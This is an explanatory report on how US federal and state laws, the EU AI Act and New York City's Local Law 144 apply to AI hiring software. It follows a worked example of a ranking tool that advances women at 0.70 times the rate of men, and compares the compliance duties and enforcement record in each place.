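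A low ratio does not make the software illegal, because under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, the company can defend the ranking by showing it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective method that does less harm. The company cannot defend the ranking by hiring enough women at the interview stage to even out the final numbers, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

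### The federal guidelines in late 2026

The guidelines may be gone by the time the company starts hiring. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger 2026, Courthouse News) reports that the office objected to liability based on unequal effects alone. The office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related. It would also let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, a standard that ranking software would probably meet easily.

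The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC appears not to have issued the rule by early December.

Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII. The EEOC acknowledges that it can issue binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so its guidelines never had the force of a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact provisions into Title VII in 1991. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions still cover AI hiring tools. Burrows says the question for any screening device is whether it measures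 what the job requires.

A woman rejected for a job will probably need her own lawyer, though. President Trump has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. By Littler's preliminary count, the EEOC filed only about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues of any kind in fiscal year 2026. She must first file a charge with the EEOC, but she can then sue the company even if the agency does nothing.

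### What each state requires

In **Colorado**, the 2026 law applies because the score determines who advances. The company must give notice before it uses the software, and Epstein Becker Green expects employers to put that notice in the job posting or on their careers page. About 250 of the 1,490 rejected applicants would be in Colorado. The company must send each of them an explanation within 30 days, and they can then correct wrong data and ask for human review. The 0.70 ratio does not itself violate the 2026 law, but a rejected woman can rely on the ratio in a claim under older discrimination law, possibly against the developer as well as the company.

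Utah's AI disclosure rules don't apply because the software ranks applications without talking to anyone, so the company owes rejected applicants nothing under them. The ratio matters only under discrimination law.

Texas's AI act covers the company but requires no notice or explanation. The attorney general would need evidence of intent beyond the 0.70 ratio. Applicants cannot sue under the act, but they can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII.

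**Virginia** has no AI statute that covers the ranking. Ungovr's *Virginia* (2026), a guide to state AI laws, found no law on private automated decisions in force as of mid-2026. The law firm Williams Mullen lists AI bills from the 2026 session that include guidance for schools and a study of independent bodies that assess AI models, but neither would help a job applicant.

Connecticut's notice duties cover only software that an employer deploys on or after October 1, 2027, so the company does not have to send notices in February. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that the new law does not address "algorithmic discrimination". But it did amend the state's older employment discrimination law, so the company cannot blame the software if a woman files a complaint, and its record of bias testing may count for or against it.

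**California's** privacy regulations apply because recruiters never see the files of people the software rejects. The company must send a detailed notice in advance and, on request, explain how it used the software. It must also offer an opt-out unless an exception applies.

The ratio could disqualify the company from one of those exceptions. Bass, Berry & Sims explain that an employer can refuse opt-outs for hiring software that assesses applicants' ability to do the job, but only if the software "does not unlawfully discriminate". If the company cannot justify the gap, it may have broken discrimination law and also, by refusing opt-outs, the privacy rules. It could avoid the opt-out problem by letting applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. California's civil-rights regulations also apply existing discrimination law to this kind of software, and a rejected woman can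 sue after filing a complaint with the state.

| State | Does an AI-specific rule apply? | Notice to applicants | What a rejected applicant can demand | Is 0.70 a problem under that rule? | Who can enforce that rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Yes | Public notice before use, explanation within 30 days of rejection | Data correction, and human review if commercially reasonable | No | Attorney general |
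| Utah | No, unless software talks to applicants | None | Nothing | No | Not applicable to the ranking |
| Texas | Yes, a ban on intentional discrimination | None | Nothing | Only as partial evidence of intent | Attorney general |
| Virginia | No | None | Nothing | No | Not applicable |
| Connecticut | Only the amendment to discrimination law | None until the October 2027 rules apply | Nothing | Yes, if unjustified | Applicants, through the state commission and courts |
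| California | Yes, privacy and civil-rights regulations | Detailed notice before use | Account of how the software was used, and an appeal if the company offers one instead of an opt-out | Yes, if unjustified | The state for privacy, applicants and the state for civil rights |

Title VII applies in all six states, so a rejected woman may have a claim in any of them. But only Colorado and California require the company to tell her about the software, so in the other four she might never suspect that it rejected her.

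In Colorado, the attorney general may also have to wait before enforcing the notice rules, because of the court order in xAI's lawsuit.

### Where the laws conflict

None of these state laws requires something that another forbids. An employer in Texas may give the explanation that Colorado requires, and one in Virginia may offer California's opt-out. Record-keeping periods differ, but a company that keeps all its records for the four years California requires also meets Colorado's three-year requirement.

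More than one state's law can apply to the same applicant. Colorado's law covers people who live in the state or apply for jobs there, and California's privacy rules cover California residents. A woman in Los Angeles who applies for the Denver job may have rights under both, so the company has to consider where she lives as well as where the job is when deciding what to send her.

Fixing the ratio is harder. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex, so the company can't add points to every woman's score. Texas's attorney general might also treat that change as intentional discrimination. Suppose the software deducts points for gaps in employment, which have little to do with dispatching trucks. If the company instead removes that deduction for everyone and the software then advances 305 men and 255 women, the ratio rises to 0.84.

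Federal officials might object even to that change if the company made it because of the ratio. The Justice Department argues in its opinion that the EEOC guidelines pressure employers into race-based decisions, and someone could make a similar argument about sex. But California's courts could hold the company liable if it kept an unjustified deduction. This is the closest to a real conflict, but it is between the current administration's view of discrimination law and the states' laws, so it would remain even if all six states had identical AI statutes.

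The company can reduce the risk by changing the software before the next round of hiring instead of reversing decisions it has already made. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. The company should also record why employment gaps do not predict job performance.

The company cannot calculate the ratio unless it knows applicants' sex, and Connecticut and California both give it reasons to test. But the EEOC has voted 2–1 to propose ending employers' yearly reports on the sex and race of their workforce. Seyfarth notes that the vote did not repeal the reports, and ending them would not stop employers from collecting the data. Some employers may still take the proposal as a reason to stop, which would leave them less able to defend their software in a state case.

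### One program for all six

A single compliance program could meet the AI-specific duties in all six states. It would have these parts:

- a written notice to every applicant before the ranking, with the software's name and purpose, how it works, the data it uses and where that data comes from;
- an explanation to everyone the software rejects, within 30 days, with a way to correct data and appeal to a trained person;
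- the risk assessment that California requires, and a bias test before each major hiring round;
- four years of records.

The notice could also satisfy Connecticut's rules when they begin to apply. Colorado accepts a public posting, but Connecticut will require written notice to the applicant, so the company might as well put the notice in the application form from the start.

The main drawback of a uniform program is that it does more than most states require. The company would send 1,490 explanations instead of about 250. Software can write most of those letters cheaply, but human review takes staff time. If one rejected applicant in 20 asks for a review and each review takes an hour, the company would spend about 75 hours on reviews, compared with about 12 if it offered them only in Colorado. But it would not have to work out which rights each applicant has.

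A large employer will probably find the uniform program simpler. A small employer that hires mostly in Texas and Virginia may prefer to follow each state's rules separately, especially since, according to Littler, California's privacy regulations generally apply only to mid-size and large for-profit employers.

No program can guarantee that the 0.70 ratio is legal. Under Colorado's statute, complying with it is no defense under other laws. Perfect notices might even make a lawsuit more likely, because more of the rejected women would know about the software.

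### What compliance costs

The best official evidence comes from California, and it is a forecast. Before it narrowed its privacy regulations, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) used industry codes to identify the sectors its rules would affect, and arrived at its first-year estimate of $3.5 billion for the whole package. Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024), in a critique for business opponents of the rules, broke the total down:

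| Part of the package | Estimated first-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.1 billion |
| Notices and opt-outs for automated decisions | $0.8 billion |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $0.4 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.2 billion |

Most of this is unrelated to hiring. The agency later narrowed the rules and cut its estimate for the automated-decision part by 83%, according to Privacy World.

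Capitol Matrix Consulting objected that the agency had counted only employees' wages and payments to contractors. The estimate left out the effects of customers opting out or companies giving up useful software. The criticism is fair, but those effects are much harder to predict than the hours needed to write a notice.

CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* cited larger figures against the rules, including $14 billion in costs over ten years and 126,000 lost jobs by 2030, and attributed them to the agency's own study. But the California Department of Finance (2024) gave an average cost of $1 billion a year over the first ten years, or about $10 billion in total. CalChamber may have added the $3.5 billion first-year cost to ten more years at $1 billion, which would count the first year twice. Its figures also cover the whole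 package, including the cybersecurity audits.

None of these estimates measures the cost of having different laws in different states. That would require comparing what an employer pays to follow six states' rules with what it would pay under one national rule of similar strictness. No academic study appears to have made that comparison for AI laws. An employer that has already paid for California's notice can reuse much of it in Colorado, so multiplying California's estimate for its own rules by the number of states would greatly overstate the cost of the patchwork.

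## Whether other legislatures follow Colorado

Legislators in other states began copying Colorado's 2024 Act before it was due to take effect. In March, Rogers (2025) reviewed that year's bills on AI bias for the tracking site BillTrack50 and found that most had a framework similar to Colorado's. The term "algorithmic discrimination" appeared in 24 bills, impact assessments in 21 and risk management in 18. MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reported dozens of bills based on Colorado's law or on Connecticut's similar 2024 bill.

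Some of these bills were stricter than Colorado's original law, with provisions it lacked. Illinois's SB 2203 would have given injured people a right to sue, and New York's S 1169 would have required an independent audit every 18 months.

### What happened to the bills modeled on the 2024 Act

When MultiState wrote, no state except Colorado had enacted such a law. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Connecticut's senators removed the duty of care from theirs, and the Texas sponsor replaced his with a much shorter one. New York's Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act would have required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "introduced" in March 2026, so it had apparently not reached a vote.

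Other kinds of broad AI bills also had trouble. Florida's Senate quickly passed an AI Bill of Rights in a special session in spring 2026, but the bill immediately died in the House, according to LexBlog. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) found that legislatures around the country had introduced many AI bills but enacted few, and that most proposals dealt with specific uses or industries.

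The best-known failures of similar bills, in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas, came in 2025, before Colorado's repeal. They probably influenced Colorado, because its legislators had less reason to keep a law that no other state had adopted. Opponents elsewhere can now argue that the only state to pass this kind of law repealed it before it took effect. But because the 2024 Act was never in force, its repeal is not evidence of how well its duties would have worked.

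Some states still impose risk-based duties through privacy law. California requires risk assessments for some automated decisions, and Connecticut requires impact assessments for some profiling. But no state now appears to have a general duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, covering jobs, housing, lending and other fields.

### Bills since May 2026

Other legislatures have had little time to copy Colorado's 2026 law. Polis signed it in mid-May, when many states' sessions were over or nearly over.

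The clearest borrowing so far was in California's AB 1018, which the Senate never put to a final vote. Connecticut's new employment rules also resemble Colorado's. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes them as covering output used to "materially influence" a decision, which is Colorado's phrase. But Connecticut's legislature finished voting on May 1, the day Rodriguez introduced Colorado's bill, so any borrowing from Colorado must have come from the draft that its working group published in March.

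The 2027 sessions will be a better test of the law's influence, though legislators will still know little about its effects. The law will have applied for only a few months, Colorado's attorney general may not enforce it until the court rules on xAI's motion, and the first official report on enforcement is due in January 2028.

Other legislatures may copy Colorado's law because companies will already be following it. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports the law firm Mintz's argument that software developers nationwide may have to write the documentation Colorado requires, because their customers in Colorado will ask for it. If Oregon, for example, passed the same requirement, those developers could send the same documents to customers there. They could reuse less of that documentation if Oregon changed the definitions, as legislatures often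 do when they adapt another state's bill.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois regulates AI in employment through its civil rights law. House Bill 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It covers most employers that have at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year. If the logistics company whose software advances women at 0.70 times the rate of men also hired dispatchers in Chicago, that ratio would be evidence of a violation of the AI provision itself, even if no one meant to disadvantage women. Colorado's 2026 law leaves the question of discriminatory effect to older statutes.

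The Illinois law also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Many American neighborhoods are still largely segregated by race, so a program that marks down applicants from certain zip codes can exclude Black applicants without using any data on race.

Illinois employers that use AI for covered employment purposes must tell their employees. The legislature left the timing, content and delivery of this notice to the state's Department of Human Rights, whose draft rules would require far more than a statement that the employer uses AI. As of June 16, 2026, the department had postponed the rulemaking, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers have therefore had to give notice since January without official instructions on how to do it.

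Governor JB Pritzker signed a very different law in Illinois on July 6. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or Senate Bill 315, addresses the risk that someone could use the largest AI models to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the law sets a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and resembles California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, both signed in late 2025. Companies must write plans for reducing risks and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

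The Illinois bill passed with broad support, as Edinger (2026) noted in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Its narrow scope probably helped, since only a handful of companies have models large enough to be covered. New York likewise enacted its large-model law in 2025 but had not passed its Colorado-style bill by March 2026.

These laws carry on one idea from the 2024 Act, that a company should look for problems before anyone is hurt, but they apply it only to catastrophes.

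### The European Union's delay

The European Union's AI Act also places duties on high-risk systems, including many that companies use in hiring and lending. Those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them until December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Companies that build high-risk AI into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval on June 29, about five weeks before the original deadline.

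One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the act, but the two European bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Colorado had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since its attorney general had not issued rules for the 2024 Act when legislators were arguing over it in May 2025.

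Unlike Colorado, the EU has postponed its high-risk duties but kept them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The European duties are not yet certain to take effect, since Colorado also postponed its law once without changing the substance, then repealed it less than nine months later. If they do, American legislators who want to revive Colorado's first design could learn from European companies' experience from 2028 onward.

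### Retreat, refinement or a different approach

A sponsor of the 2024 Act blames lobbyists for its repeal, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes the legislature for removing "many important safety and testing requirements".

Supporters of the new law describe a careful compromise. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026) reports that witnesses at the Senate hearing stressed that an unusual mix of groups had spent six months and hundreds of hours on the bill. PYMNTS calls the law a refinement. MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate* says the rewrite removed a "vague" standard of algorithmic discrimination, although the 2024 Act covered only treatment or impact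 that was already unlawful.

Mintz's argument that Colorado moved from regulating technology to regulating its real-world outcomes is partly right. Most of the new duties concern a decision about one person, whereas the old law required companies to manage a system's risks for everyone it might affect. But the 2024 Act also applied only to systems involved in consequential decisions, so it never regulated AI apart from its uses. And the new law addresses outcomes only one at a time, while most discrimination by software would show up only when many outcomes are compared.

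Mintz also says the new law requires companies to assess potential harms, but the legislature dropped mandatory impact assessments. The firm's claim that the law covers a wider range of software is better supported, since the definition no longer depends on AI. Mintz also calls the new "materially influence" test broader than the old one, which is less convincing because the new test requires an actual effect on the decision.

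Companies now owe the public much less, as the sponsor's complaint implies, but lobbying alone does not explain the bill, because the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado supported it. The rewrite improves the law by dividing liability more clearly and providing a workable list of exclusions. Other legislatures could adopt both changes without dropping the duty of care.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the repeal as part of a national trend toward narrower AI laws, but notes that Colorado's remaining rules are broader than comparable ones in other states. A state that copied the 2026 law would therefore give most of its residents new rights, even though the law reduced regulation in Colorado.

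### New York City's hiring-tool law

Colorado's 2026 law depends on companies telling people that they used software to help make decisions about them. New York City's Local Law 144 has required something similar since July 2023 for software used in hiring and promotion.

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, much as the four-fifths rule does. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men can comply if it publishes that result. The employer may still be breaking discrimination law.

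The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on something else. If two employers used the same ranking program, the law would cover one that gave the ranking 50% of the weight but not one that gave it 30% and interviews 40%, and candidates have no way to see those weights.

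In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent notices by email, or may still have been looking for an auditor. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the law required one. For the same reason, they could not work out whether the law was reducing discrimination.

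A later, larger search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and located audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. Some of that software may do little more than store applications, so the gap between the two figures overstates how many audits were missing, but this probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

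The published results looked good. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a discrimination suit. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, and a large discrimination case can cost more.

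Missing data could also make the results look better than they were. Suppose an audit covers 100 men and 100 women, and the software advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women, a ratio of 0.90. The auditor leaves out another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If they were 60 women, 12 of whom advanced, and 40 men, 20 of whom advanced, the true ratio was 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the published results could fall below 0.8, depending on who the missing applicants were.

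### The comptroller's audit and what followed

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had received few complaints about the law. She also acknowledged in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first".

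That December, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's public-service line, and 75% never reached the department.

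The misrouted calls help explain why the department had so few complaints, but better routing would not fully solve the problem. The city invites people on its web page to report an employer that used a covered tool without the required audit or notices. An applicant who received no notice would first have to find out that the employer had used the tool.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and written procedures for complaints. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its priorities. Levine has said his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The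 Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring and other workplace algorithms affect employees.

It is not clear whether these changes have led to any penalties under Local Law 144.

### What New York's experience can predict for Colorado

| Feature | New York City | Colorado from 2027 |
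|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Hiring and promotion | Seven fields, including jobs, housing and lending |
| Role of the software | Decides alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules them | More than a minimal factor that affects the outcome |
| Bias testing | Yearly audit with a public summary | Not required |
| Explanation after a rejection | Not required | Within 30 days |
| Human review | Only if the employer offers it or another law requires it | If commercially reasonable |
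| Highest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | Probably $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to cure |

New York's 3% notice rate is a poor forecast for Colorado. The students searched soon after the law took effect and looked only at websites. New York employers could also avoid the law by giving a score slightly less weight than an interview. In Colorado, that score would very likely be more than a minimal factor, and if the recruiter had reviewed it, the attorney general's rules would presume that it influenced the decision.

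Posting a notice also carries less risk for Colorado companies. A New York employer has to publish figures that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use against it, while a Colorado employer only has to disclose that it uses the software and how people can learn more. Companies may therefore comply with that part of Colorado's law much more often than New York's experience suggests.

Null compliance is likely to be a problem in Colorado too. Companies there initially decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they do not register with the state. If researchers searched the websites of 391 Colorado employers in June 2027 and found 13 notices, they could not tell how many of the other 378 had broken the law. The attorney general could investigate individual companies but would have little new money to do so.

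Colorado's individual explanations could lead to more complaints than New York received. An applicant in Denver who gets a letter saying that a low score led to her rejection knows which company to ask, what data to check and what to report if nobody answers. New York's law doesn't give rejected applicants such specific information. But a Colorado employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply won't send the letter, so its applicants will know no more than those in New York.

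New York's experience is least informative about human review, because employers there generally do not have to offer it. It is unclear whether Colorado's reviewers will change many decisions, and the state's yearly enforcement reports will not show this because they count lawsuits and cure periods, not reviews.

Colorado will also have no equivalent of New York's published audits. Those audits were incomplete and hard to find, but researchers could use them to calculate ratios and point out what was missing. Under Colorado's law, a company could send every required letter without anyone outside the company learning whether its software rejects more women than men.

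Other legislatures could avoid some of these problems with little effort. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public repository for audits, and a state that copied Colorado's law could require companies to file their notices in a similar repository. The attorney general could then compare the filings with developers' customer lists and ask companies that had not filed why they thought the law did not cover them.
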